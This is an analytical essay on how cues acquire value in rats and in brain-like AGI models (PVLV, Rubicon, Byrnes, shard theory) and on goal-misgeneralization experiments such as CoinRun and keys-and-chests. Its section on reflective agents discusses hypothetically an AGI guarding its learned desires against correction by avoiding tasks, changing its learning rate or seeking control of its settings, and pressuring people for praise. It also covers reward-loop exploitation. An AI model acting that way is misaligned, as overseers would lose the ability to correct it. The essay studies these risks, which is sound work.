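In *Rats that sign-track are resistant to Pavlovian but not instrumental extinction*, Ahrens and colleagues (2016) used a lever and food pellets to classify rats as sign-trackers or goal-trackers, then stopped delivering the pellets. Goal-trackers gave up visiting the cup much sooner than sign-trackers gave up approaching the lever.

In other experiments, periods with pellets alternated with periods without them, and a signal indicated which kind of period it was. Goal-trackers were again quicker to adjust. But when the rats had to work for food, the two types were equally good at telling the periods apart, so sign-trackers are not simply slow to notice that food has stopped coming. Ahrens and colleagues suggest that an attractive cue holds the animal's attention, so the animal keeps responding to it without reward.

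The two responses give a rat different information, which weakens the comparison. A goal-tracker that puts its nose in the cup immediately finds it empty, while a sign-tracker at the lever may not check. A sign-tracker could also learn less from each missing pellet. If α were 0.1 for gains but 0.02 for losses, twenty unrewarded presentations would leave 67% of the lever's value instead of 12%. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could make the empty feeder equally obvious to every rat, perhaps by pairing each pellet with a sound during training, so that the sound's absence would show that no pellet had fallen.

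The difference between the types may also matter after extinction. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* cites evidence that sign-trackers are more likely to relapse into seeking a drug when they meet its cues, even if they have to cross an electrified barrier to get it. Drugs may change the brain in ways that food doesn't, so this is weaker evidence about food cues. For ordinary rewards, Ahrens's results support slow extinction in some animals, but they don't show that a cue's value lasts indefinitely.

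### A cue for a cue

Value can also spread to cues that have never come directly before a reward. In second-order conditioning, which Pavlov first described, an animal learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents a light before the tone, without giving food, and the animal starts to respond to the light as well.

TD learning explains this. When the tone replaces the light, the error is γV(tone) − V(light), which is positive as long as the tone's discounted value is higher than the light's value. But the tone also loses value on these trials because no food follows it, so experimenters usually include other trials in which the tone still brings food.

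Simulation 3c in the 2020 version of PVLV follows this procedure. On half of the trials, food follows the tone. On the other half, the light comes on first and goes off as the tone begins. The dopamine burst that the tone causes helps the light gain value, and soon the light causes a burst too.

A second-order cue can still produce a response after the cue that gave it value has been extinguished. Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, review experiments in which Rizley and Rescorla extinguished the first cue after second-order conditioning. Animals responded less to that cue, but as much as before to the second-order cue. Other researchers have repeated this result in rats and in people, although some attempts with people have failed.

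Holland and Rescorla (1975) made the food less valuable instead. Rats then responded less to the cue that had come before the food, but their response to the second-order cue did not change. Seitz and colleagues conclude that a second-order cue usually carries a general good or bad value, without bringing the first cue or a specific food to mind.

PVLV can explain the first of these results better than the second. In the model, the light has its own link to the food neurons, and an exception for the tone doesn't apply to the light, so extinguishing the tone should leave the light's value largely intact. But both cues act through the same food neurons. If a designer made the model sensitive to devaluation by turning those neurons down, both cues would lose value, whereas in real rats only the tone did.

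Lesion studies raise another problem for PVLV, which places most of this learning in the basolateral amygdala. According to Seitz and colleagues, damaging that region before an animal learns that a tone predicts food prevents second-order conditioning. If the damage comes after that stage but before the light appears, the animal can still learn about the light. The region seems necessary for the tone to gain value, but not always for the light to gain value from the tone. When the outcome is painful, blocking activity there just before the light and tone are paired does prevent learning about the light, which fits PVLV better.

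The timing of the cues also matters. Rescorla (1982) found that when the two cues came at the same time, extinguishing one did reduce the response to the other. Mollick and colleagues suggest that in this case animals link the two cues to each other, somewhere outside the circuits that PVLV describes.

For an AGI, the equivalent could be a progress bar that fills up just before a green tick appears. If its builders extinguished its response to the tick, the system might stop caring about ticks but still seek full progress bars. It might do so even after it stopped wanting praise, if the bar had the kind of general value that Holland and Rescorla's results suggest. Correcting one proxy would then leave earlier proxies in the chain intact.

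### When a second-order cue turns into bad news

Second-order conditioning is odd because the light is a perfect sign that food will not come. Mollick and colleagues call the animal's positive response "irrational from a purely predictive framework", and suggest that it comes from a usually useful rule of thumb. With enough training, animals learn the true relationship. Yin and colleagues (1994) found that a second-order cue first produces a response and later becomes a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that suppresses the response to other cues for food. This happens if the tone is still followed by food on trials without the light.

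A simple calculation shows how one cue can go through both stages. Suppose that on each trial, the light's link to food closes 30% of the remaining gap to its maximum of 0.6, while its link to missing food closes 5% of the gap to its maximum of 1.

| Trials with light and tone | Link to food | Link to missing food | Net value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
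| 50 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.32 |

PVLV produces the reversal only if the light is still active when the food fails to arrive, so Mollick and colleagues ran a second version of Simulation 3c in which the light stayed on until then. The dopamine burst to the light became a pause. They treat the longer light as a substitute for the animal's memory of it, since the model has no working memory. The simulation shows that remembering the light would be enough to reverse its value, but doesn't explain why the reversal takes animals so many trials.

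An AGI with an excellent memory might get through the first stage faster than a rat. If full progress bars led to ticks but never to praise, it could connect the bar with the missing praise even minutes later. But the correction would depend on ticks still predicting praise at other times. If praise had stopped altogether, the system would have no reason to expect it after a tick, so it would learn little about the bar when no praise came.

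### Leaving a cue and returning to it

PVLV's amygdala pathway passes on rises in value but not falls, so an AGI that could switch a tick on and off might collect one dopamine burst after another. Designers have encountered a similar problem when giving artificial agents extra rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

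Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) explained how to avoid this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Suppose the potential is 0 at the start and 0.5 at the halfway point, and γ is 0.9. Riding to the halfway point earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Riding back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is worth −0.45 from the start because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing overall. Over any longer route, the potentials of the states in between cancel in the same way, so the extra reward can't change which behaviour is best.

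The TD error contains the same difference, with the learned value V in place of Φ, so a TD learner gains nothing by circling a cue, a protection that PVLV lacks.

The following is an inference from PVLV's equations, not a published result. It assumes that a dopamine burst strengthens whatever the agent has just done.

Suppose a tick has a value of 0.8, and an AGI can close and reopen the window that shows it. If the tick kept its value, reopening the window ten times would produce bursts adding up to 8. But the AGI would get no praise, so the tick's value should fall. If it fell by a tenth each time, the bursts would be 0.8, 0.72, 0.648 and so on, and even an endless series would add up to only 0.8/0.1 = 8.

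This limit applies to one context. If the AGI opened the tick in a different program, the learned exception might not apply, and it could collect up to 8 again. An agent with many contexts could sustain the habit for a long time by switching whenever a tick became less rewarding.

The dopamine pause at the missing praise would also reduce the benefit, but it might come too late to discourage opening the window. If praise normally came eight seconds after a tick, and the AGI closed the window after one second, the pause would come seven seconds after it had left. By then the AGI might be doing useful work, which the pause would discourage instead. But the burst would come immediately after the AGI opened the window.

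An even faster loop might avoid the pause altogether. Mollick and colleagues say it is unknown whether the brain can time several expected rewards at once, or whether a new cue can restart the timer. If reopening the window restarted an eight-second timer, an AGI that reopened it every second would get the bursts but never reach the moment when praise was overdue, so it would never learn that the praise was missing.

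Second-order learning would also weaken the loop. The closed window would regularly come before the tick, so it would start to gain value itself. If the closed window were worth 0.6, opening it would raise amygdala activity by only 0.2, and the burst would be small too. The closer the window's value came to the tick's, the less there would be to gain from the loop. This requires the AGI to perceive the closed window as a distinct cue, so it would fail if the way back to the tick were different every time.

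Rats in the new-response test do something similar when they poke a port to bring back a lever for a few seconds. They usually lose interest, which suggests that such brakes work in a single chamber with a single cue. Builders could add a more reliable brake by letting falls in value cause pauses, except at the end of a primary reward. That would remove the net gain from circling while keeping the benefit that led Mollick and colleagues to include the asymmetry.

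### A cue that never goes unrewarded

Extinction requires the agent to meet the cue, notice that the reward is missing, and learn from that. If this never happens, n is 0 and the formula V(1 − α)^n leaves V unchanged, however much time has passed.

Conditioned inhibitors are an example of values that last because nothing contradicts them. If an animal has learned that a light means no food, presenting the light alone does not weaken that association. No food comes, as the animal expected, so it has no error to learn from. PVLV reproduces this result.

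An AGI could unintentionally protect a positive value in a similar way. If it chose tasks from users who reliably gave praise after a tick, it would rarely see a tick without praise, so the tick would keep its full value. The system would never find out what it would do if ticks stopped leading to praise, and its builders would see the same behaviour whether it wanted the tick or the praise.

They could also prevent extinction by accident. If they switched off learning before release, α would be 0, and the tick would keep its value however many times it appeared without praise. If the system were working towards a tick that it expected to see only once, at the end of a long project, extinction could not begin until the project was finished.

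## From valued cues to goals an agent plans for

A rat that gnaws a lever is reacting to something in front of it. To plan for levers, it would have to think of a lever when none was there, work out how to get one, and prefer futures that contained one. The rats' behavior in the lever experiments doesn't require any of this. Even a rat that pokes a port to bring the lever back could have learned to do so because dopamine bursts followed earlier pokes, without imagining the lever.

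Whether premise 4 holds depends on how a planner judges an outcome it has only imagined. If it uses the outcome's stored value, a cue with enough stored value could become a goal in itself. If it counts only the drives the outcome would satisfy, a cue could only be a means of satisfying them. Randall O'Reilly's group has extended PVLV into a planner that is close to the second design. Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2020 version of PVLV, have both argued that brains mostly use stored value.

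### Goals anchored in drives

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argued that people mostly start from a goal and look for actions that would achieve it, which takes less computation than imagining the results of every possible action. They objected to theories in which an animal only reacts to cues and rewards. In their definition, a goal links an emotionally meaningful outcome with a way of perceiving progress towards it and a plan of action. Hunger isn't a goal by this definition, because it doesn't specify an end state. It can lead someone to adopt the goal of eating, but someone busy with something else can ignore it.

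The group later developed this theory into Rubicon, named after the river Julius Caesar crossed to commit himself to war. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, the group's online account of the model, divides behaviour into selecting a goal and pursuing it. During selection, the agent explores until it meets a cue. The amygdala identifies the primary reward that the cue predicts, as in PVLV. Different regions of the frontal cortex then represent the expected outcome, the cost and a plan. *boa* (2023), the notes to an early program based on the model, divides these roles in the same way. The regions adjust to one another until they settle on a combination. If it is good enough, the basal ganglia approve it, and the frontal cortex maintains it until the agent succeeds or gives up.

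Drives affect goal selection in the basal ganglia. According to the software's documentation, *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model*, each kind of primary reward has its own group of gating neurons, which can fire only while they receive input from the matching drive. A food cue activates the amygdala's food neurons whether or not the animal is hungry, but only a hungry animal can make the food its goal. The gating neurons select among the goals that a current drive allows, based on the benefits and drawbacks learned through dopamine signals.

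A cue's learned value therefore affects how strongly it favors a plan, but no plan can form without the drive. Suppose a green tick activates a brain-like AGI's praise neurons at a strength of 0.8. While the AGI wants praise, seeing the tick can lead to a plan to get some. If its builders switch off the praise drive, the tick still activates those neurons at 0.8, but no plan can follow.

Rubicon also changes how a cue triggers dopamine. O'Reilly's group no longer thinks the PPTg detects rises in amygdala activity. In the new model, a midbrain region permits a dopamine burst when a cue first appears, because it responds strongly to new stimuli and then quickly adapts. A goal the agent is already pursuing suppresses this permission, which reduces distraction. Both features should weaken the loop in which an AGI closes and reopens a window to see the same tick again.

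### Commitment and giving up

An agent in Rubicon weighs costs and benefits critically while choosing a goal. Once it has chosen, it mainly values finishing. The group thinks the active goal should usually last only seconds to minutes, while longer projects stay in the background and influence which short goals the agent picks.

O'Reilly and colleagues proposed in 2014 that progress towards an active goal releases dopamine a little at a time, which reinforces both actions and subgoals. They used this idea to explain why exercise machines have progress meters and why so many airline passengers play solitaire. If a progress bar worked the same way for an AGI, it could reinforce behaviour long before the AGI received any praise.

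Progress also affects when the agent gives up. The documentation has the formula

chance of giving up = 1 / (1 + C/G)

where C is the total weight in favour of continuing and G is the total weight in favour of giving up. Costs and benefits contribute to these totals, and so do the time at which the agent expected the reward and its rate of progress. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an AGI is waiting for praise that is now overdue.

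| Factor | Adds to G | Adds to C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0.3 and benefit of 0.8, both with a weight of 2 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Praise is overdue | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| No progress | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.41 | 1.61 |

The chance of giving up is 1.41/3.02, or 47%. If the AGI were progressing at a rate of 0.5, the model would add 0.5 to C and subtract 0.5 from G, lowering the chance to 30%. The documentation measures progress by distance to the goal. An AGI that measured progress by ticks could keep working on a task after praise had become unlikely, as long as ticks kept appearing.

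### Why a cue might stay a means

If a brain-like AGI worked like Rubicon, the argument for terminal proxy goals would probably fail at premise 4. The model represents the outcome of a goal with neurons for primary rewards. An AGI's builders could add neurons for praise, but the model has none for ticks, and learning doesn't create them. A tick can activate the praise neurons and so lead to a plan, but the plan's goal is praise. If the praise doesn't come, the agent gives up, registers a failure, and expects less from the tick next time.

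A tick could still do nearly everything that a lever does for a sign-tracker. It could trigger dopamine, attract the AGI's camera, and regain its pull in a new setting after extinction. This might make the AGI easy to distract, or wrong about when praise was coming. But the AGI would be wrong about a means, and its builders could correct its behaviour by turning down one drive, without finding every cue linked to that drive.

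Rubicon also answers McDougall's objection that people who get dressed every day for decades don't come to do it for its own sake. Practice makes dressing easier but doesn't create a drive for it.

O'Reilly's group considers this anchoring important. In its account, primary rewards "ground the motivational system", and drives determine how much each reward is worth. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience gives drives the same role in the group's wider model of the brain, where they motivate the whole goal system. The documentation includes one drive unrelated to bodily needs, a drive to explore new things. It lets an unfamiliar cue prompt a goal before the cue has predicted any reward. The agent's interest in the cue fades once it learns what, if anything, the cue leads to, so this drive is an unlikely source of lasting proxy goals.

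Solitaire is harder to explain because moving cards around a screen satisfies no obvious need, yet people do it for hours. If progress is enough to keep them playing, primary rewards have little control over their behaviour once they have started. O'Reilly's group could add a drive for progress or for mastering a skill. But adding a drive for every new pursuit has the same weakness as proposing hidden rewards to explain the miser, as Skinner's followers might. O'Reilly and colleagues recognise a similar danger in calling anything that drives behaviour a goal.

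Rubicon also hasn't yet been shown to explain goals such as writing a book. Its simulated agent resembles a rodent choosing between the arms of a maze, and the part of the Computational Cognitive Neuroscience page on drives is unfinished. The group describes planning something one has never done as a central unsolved problem, which it hopes Rubicon will solve. The model shows how a planner could keep treating cues as means to a goal, but not that a planner as capable as a person could work this way.

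### Thoughts that score well

In Byrnes's model, a plan is one kind of thought, and the brain scores thoughts as they occur. His example is a craving for prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before the first bite, a person already has a model of the world that includes cakes, forks and bakeries, but has no strong feelings about this cake. The first bite is delicious, and fixed circuits in the brainstem, which also take hunger into account, respond to the taste much more strongly than the learned evaluators predicted. The evaluators then update by assigning value to the thought active at the time, which was of eating prinsesstårta.

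Two years later, an idle thought about the cake still scores a little above zero. The score is higher for a vague idea of how to get some, higher again for a workable plan, and highest for lifting a forkful. Because the brain tends to keep a thought that scores better than the last one, the person moves from daydreaming to planning and eventually calls a bakery. The evaluators learned this ordering over the person's lifetime, as idle thoughts sometimes led to plans, and plans to rewards.

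A reader objected that vividly imagining the taste of cake should activate the idea of eating it much more than looking up a cash machine on a map would, although the map is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain signals that distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart. He added that the evaluators learn to use these signals early in life. This is plausible, but Byrnes doesn't identify the signals, and he later rewrote the passage to avoid committing to what they are.

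The same process could make ticks desirable. Suppose that ticks and praise always occur together in training, and that the AGI's evaluators learn by the Rescorla-Wagner rule and add up the values of everything in a thought. If praise is worth 1 and the ideas of ticks and praise are equally active each time, the two ideas share the credit.

| Imagined result of a plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Praise and a tick | 1 |
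| Praise without a tick | 0.5 |
| A tick without praise | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 |

If earning praise took effort worth 0.7 and faking a tick took 0.1, the AGI would prefer to fake the tick, since 0.5 − 0.1 is more than 1 − 0.7. It might do so knowing that no praise would follow. The tick would then be an end in Rigoli's sense, because its score doesn't depend on what it leads to.

Byrnes argues that an agent can know that something would be rewarding without having learned to value it. He has read that cocaine causes intense feelings, but because he has never taken it, imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved. Evaluators learn much more from experience than from hearsay. An AGI would judge its plans with its current evaluators, even if its world model predicted that the resulting rewards would be different.

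But evaluators could learn that a tick without praise is worthless, just as they learn to discount fantasies, instead of simply adding up values. They would need training in which ticks sometimes came without praise, so the risk is greatest when a proxy and its reward have always occurred together.

Byrnes once suggested that the brain makes no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end, because it treats all thoughts that score well the same way. In January 2026 he deleted the passage, saying everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. His model explains how a tick could gain value in planning, but it has no clear point at which a means becomes an end.

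### What Byrnes would change in PVLV

Byrnes has drawn heavily on PVLV, but he disagrees with it about how drives affect value. In the 2020 model, a single dopamine signal trains the whole amygdala, and the type of dopamine receptor on a neuron determines whether the neuron learns from good news or bad. Byrnes objects that the same bodily response can be good news or bad. Salivating at the prospect of salt is a good sign in an animal that lacks salt and a bad sign in one that has just eaten too much of it. He would train different predictions with separate signals.

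Byrnes would also place the hypothalamus and brainstem between the amygdala and the dopamine neurons. The amygdala would predict salt, and these older regions would determine how valuable salt was to the body at that moment. Jessica Mollick, first author of the 2020 paper, told him that information about the body can reach PVLV's ventral striatum through the hypothalamus and frontal cortex. Byrnes still suspects that this would disrupt learning, though he acknowledges he may be missing something.

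Rubicon adds drives at the basal ganglia, which partly addresses his objection. However, a gate that opens or closes can't by itself turn disgust into attraction, and that change did occur in the rats that suddenly needed salt.

### Near and distant rewards

In Byrnes's revision, the brain makes both a general estimate of how good a thought is and specific predictions about the body, such as that something salty is about to reach the tongue. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he proposes that the specific predictions spread back only seconds from a reward, while general value can spread back over months. In his example, someone must find a proper job before the person they love will date them. Checking the spelling in a cover letter has some appeal because it might lead to a date, but it doesn't make their heart race.

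Suppose a specific prediction loses half its strength with each second of delay, and general value loses 1%. For a reward ten seconds away, the specific prediction keeps about 0.1% of its strength and general value keeps 90%. A drive that acted only through specific predictions would have almost no direct influence on a plan that took an hour, so the plan would depend on cached value.

Byrnes bases this on experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Surprisingly, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty before they saw the lever or chain. In the final test, these rats strongly preferred the lever.

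This result is important for premise 4. The second group had never pressed the lever while thirsty, and pressing it during the test produced nothing, so reinforcement of the press can't explain their preference. They seem to have known that the lever produced sugar water and used a cached value for sugar water when thirsty to judge that outcome, which they expected but couldn't see. But sugar water was a primary reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a planner would also use the cached value of a cue.

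In Balleine's 1992 study, full rats kept pressing a lever for food, but mostly didn't walk over and open the flap that gave them access to it. This supports the idea that an action's distance from the reward matters. The rats behaved as though they still wanted access to food they no longer wanted to eat. The flap may have smelled of food, which could have reminded them that they were full. A more systematic study in 1995 found the same pattern. Direct experience of the food in the new hunger state mattered slightly for actions just before the reward and more for earlier ones.

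These results are hard to reconcile with Rubicon. If a full animal's hunger drive is off, Rubicon implies that the animal shouldn't be able to adopt the goal of getting food, yet the rats kept pressing. Even if pressing had become a habit that no longer needed a goal, that wouldn't explain why thirsty rats' choice between lever and chain depended on whether they had drunk sugar water while thirsty. Rats seem to need experience before a new drive changes their more distant plans, which is closer to Byrnes's view.

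An AGI with this weakness might begin long projects to earn praise that it no longer wanted and lose interest just before finishing them. Byrnes suggests avoiding this by training a separate evaluator for each drive and combining the results using adjustable weights. If a tick had a value of 0.6 from praise and 0.2 from curiosity, setting the weight on praise to zero would immediately reduce the tick's value to 0.2, however far ahead the AGI was planning.

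### An experiment that could decide

We could test whether a planner treats a cue as an end by giving rats a lever that produces a light and a chain that produces a tone, before either signal means anything to them. We would then remove the lever and chain and repeatedly turn on the light before giving the rats food. Next, we would let them eat as much of the food as they wanted and taste it again while full, so that they learned it was worth little to them in that state. Finally, while they were still full, we would return the lever and chain, but neither would produce its signal.

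A preference for the lever would be strong evidence for premise 4. No press would have produced a light that had value, so dopamine bursts couldn't have taught the rats the preference. They also wouldn't be working for food they wanted. Byrnes's model allows this result but doesn't guarantee it, since an evaluator might learn that the light is worth little to a full animal. Rubicon rules it out unless some other drive is active. A second group that had seen the light and food at unrelated times would show whether rats simply like lights better than tones.

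Without such an experiment, the evidence for premise 4 comes from two separate findings. Parkinson's work with rats shows that a cue can keep its stored value after its reward has been spoiled, and Dickinson and Balleine's work with rats shows that stored value can guide action towards an absent outcome. It is reasonable to guess that one brain would do both with the same cue, but this still needs testing.

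### Freedom as a conditioned stimulus

People plan for things much more abstract than levers. Herd thinks their preferences are largely the estimates of a critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that predicts future reward. He assigns this role in the brain mainly to the amygdala and the dopamine system. In the most extreme version of his hypothesis, someone who values freedom gets a burst of dopamine when the idea of freedom comes to mind. Herd argues that people need such values because they can't trace every plan through to food or shelter.

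Herd acknowledges that no direct evidence shows how the dopamine system treats abstract ideas. Brain scans show similar responses to money and social approval, but people have used money to buy many primary rewards, and approval may be rewarding without learning. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) found dopamine responses in monkeys to the prospect of learning how much water was coming, although the information couldn't change the amount. Information is more abstract than a light, but here it still concerned water that the monkeys were about to receive.

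According to Rigoli, no one has tested whether abstract concepts acquire value as lights and levers do. Researchers could test this by rewarding people whenever a group of shapes had some hidden property, such as symmetry, and then making the reward worthless. If people still gave up money or time to see new symmetrical patterns, the value would belong to the concept rather than to any particular picture. The property would have to be one that people didn't already like, which might rule out symmetry.

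One reader of Herd's argument doubted that a critic could safely value anything, because a system that can reward itself by thinking could just think pleasant thoughts. On this view, its values would need a firm basis in survival or built-in social motives. Herd replied that experience corrects such mistakes. Someone who daydreams about meat all afternoon will be hungry in the evening, so the critic will learn that daydreaming doesn't lead to food.

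That reply works best for concrete goals. A person who pursues freedom may wait years for any result, and may never find out whether it satisfied the drives that first gave the idea its value. Abstract proxies would then get less correction than cues like the tick. They could also take more forms, so if an AGI came to value the idea of approved work, extinguishing its response to green ticks would leave signatures, completed checklists and thank-you notes as attractive as before.

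Herd sees the same process as an opportunity. If builders could get an AGI to think about human flourishing, they could raise the critic's response to that thought to its maximum, and the AGI would treat flourishing as a goal. Byrnes makes a similar proposal, in which he asks how the builders would know they had found the concept of flourishing and not the concept of a person saying the words. If they had found the latter, they would be giving the AGI a proxy goal themselves.

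### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory centres on learned desires. Suppose a toddler drinks juice and finds it rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink. At first, this strengthening does little more than make the toddler reach for a carton in view. As the toddler learns more about the world, the same learned influence can favour a plan to go to the kitchen, where the juice is. The toddler wants the juice rather than the reward that created the desire for it. Turner and Pope call each such influence a shard, and hold that a person's values consist of many shards that become active in different situations.

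Byrnes also denies that an agent judges its plans by the reward it expects. His model differs from shard theory mainly in how the agent stores what it has learned. In his model, the evaluators score every thought, so a tick could affect plans whenever the AGI thought of it. In shard theory, a desire for ticks might influence plans only in situations like those where ticks had led to praise, so an AGI might scheme to get ticks while working at a screen and never think of them while controlling a robot. This dependence on context fits the way extinguished responses return in some rooms and not in others, though PVLV can explain that too. Unlike PVLV, shard theory has no equations that predict how strong a desire will become.

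A reader told Herd that the critic in his own brain would respond strongly if he took heroin, yet he doesn't want to take it. He argued that his reluctance must be stored in his learned habits of thought and action, so someone who examined only his critic would miss it. Herd replied that the critic had trained those habits, and that both systems probably store some of the preference. If Herd is right, builders who reset an AGI's critic might leave behind habits that still lead it to seek ticks.

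### Whether a reflective agent would keep the value

Unlike a rat, an AGI might notice that it wants ticks and ask itself whether it should. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that an AGI will usually try to protect its desires from change, because an agent that stops wanting something in the distant future is less likely to get it. For example, someone who has spent years working to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. Byrnes regards this as a strong tendency with exceptions, because people also have desires about what sort of person to be, and often welcome changes in what they want.

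Whether an AGI would keep its desire for ticks could depend on how strong the desire was when it decided. Suppose the AGI would complete 100 useful tasks without the desire, but with it would complete 95 and spend the remaining time producing ten pointless ticks. If it values each task at 1, losing the desire is worth 100. If it values each tick at 0.2, keeping the desire is worth 95 + 2 = 97, so it would choose to lose it. If it values each tick at 0.8, keeping the desire is worth 95 + 8 = 103, so it would keep it. This assumes that the AGI only adds up its present desires and has no separate wish to be free of pointless ones.

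An agent that wants the world to contain many ticks has a reason to protect that desire, unlike an agent that is only momentarily attracted to a tick on the screen. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that desires about future outcomes could eventually crowd out desires to behave in certain ways, such as honestly. If so, reflection would favour the proxy goals that had already become long-term aims, which are also the more dangerous ones.

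An AGI could protect its desire in several ways. Byrnes has always avoided smoking because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could similarly avoid any task that might change what it wants. If it knew about extinction, it could turn down work in which ticks came without praise. It could also change its own learning rate, which people can't do. Byrnes agreed with a reader that an AGI would want to control any setting that let people redirect its desires.

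The builders could act early and keep training the AGI until it no longer cares about ticks, but Byrnes thinks that too much of this training creates a different problem. The more closely an AGI's desires match its reward function, the more they also match the function's mistakes. If the function rewards positive feedback, an AGI that has completely lost interest in ticks might threaten people until they praise it. Stopping the updates early would prevent some of this, but could leave the AGI with whichever proxies it had picked up by then. Byrnes has no solution, and thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time would be too crude.

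He is more interested in allowing updates only in certain situations, which he thinks is part of how human compassion works. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. So people can care about suffering they will never see, and don't learn to ignore it just because ignoring it has no consequences for them. But the same rule could protect a proxy from being unlearned. If an AGI learned to value ticks while users were present, and its evaluators updated only when users were present, it could see thousands of unrewarded ticks from automatic checks and still want ticks as much as before.

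## Proxy goals in artificial agents

Researchers can't yet test a brain-like AGI as they have tested rats, but they have tested simpler programs that learn from reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the classic experiments. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The agents in these experiments got the intended rewards throughout training, so a badly written reward function can't explain their behavior.

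### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

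Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no detectable difference to them. In another test, the researchers let the agents pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. Anyone who inferred an agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall. This supports the reader's warning to Herd that a critic holds only part of what an agent has learned.

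Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it far less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had also appeared over quite a large region during training.

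Sometimes an agent's training isn't enough to predict which proxy it will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so the preference must have come from the way the network learns. The builders of an AGI might likewise know everything about its training and still not know whether it had learned to value a green tick's colour or its shape.

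### Keys and chests

The wall in CoinRun resembles the rat's lever because it accompanies the reward but does nothing to produce it. In the keys-and-chests task, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, the agent needs the proxy, a key, to earn the reward. The agent moves through a maze and picks up keys. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest, which earns a reward and uses up the key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

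The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. The corner of the screen displayed the keys an agent was already carrying, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests stayed shut.

Even if the agents had kept learning during the test, the reward would have given them little incentive to change. Their discount factor was 0.999 per step. An agent that took 15 steps to fetch each of seven useless keys would reach its last chest 105 steps late, when the chest would still be worth 90% (0.999^105) of its full value. A proxy goal that reduces discounted reward this little could last a long time in a system that never stops learning.

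The keys also resemble the poker chips of Wolfe's chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees were still learning when they encountered worthless chips. The agents had stopped learning, so we can't tell whether they had come to value keys for their own sake. They may only have learned a routine of collecting every key and then opening chests, which had not reduced their reward in training.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle this either. It requires that the agent get low reward in the new setting, and that the pursuit of some goal explain its behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define how low the reward has to be. When Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a grid world, it assigned a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to paths that led efficiently to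 the wrong place, and 7% to mostly random paths. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and an agent could follow an efficient path without ever imagining where it led.

### More recent evidence

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a rebuilt version of the keys-and-chests environment to test how often training must separate a proxy from the reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the levels had surplus keys. In a maze where a dish usually marked the cheese, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough for agents to learn to seek the cheese.

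Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1, and an agent that follows the proxy scores 1 in ordinary levels but 0 in levels that separate the proxy from the reward. If those levels make up 1% of training, the agent averages 0.99. Training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce this agent, even though it would score 0 if every level separated the proxy from the reward.

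Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a second program that looks for levels where the agent has the most regret:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

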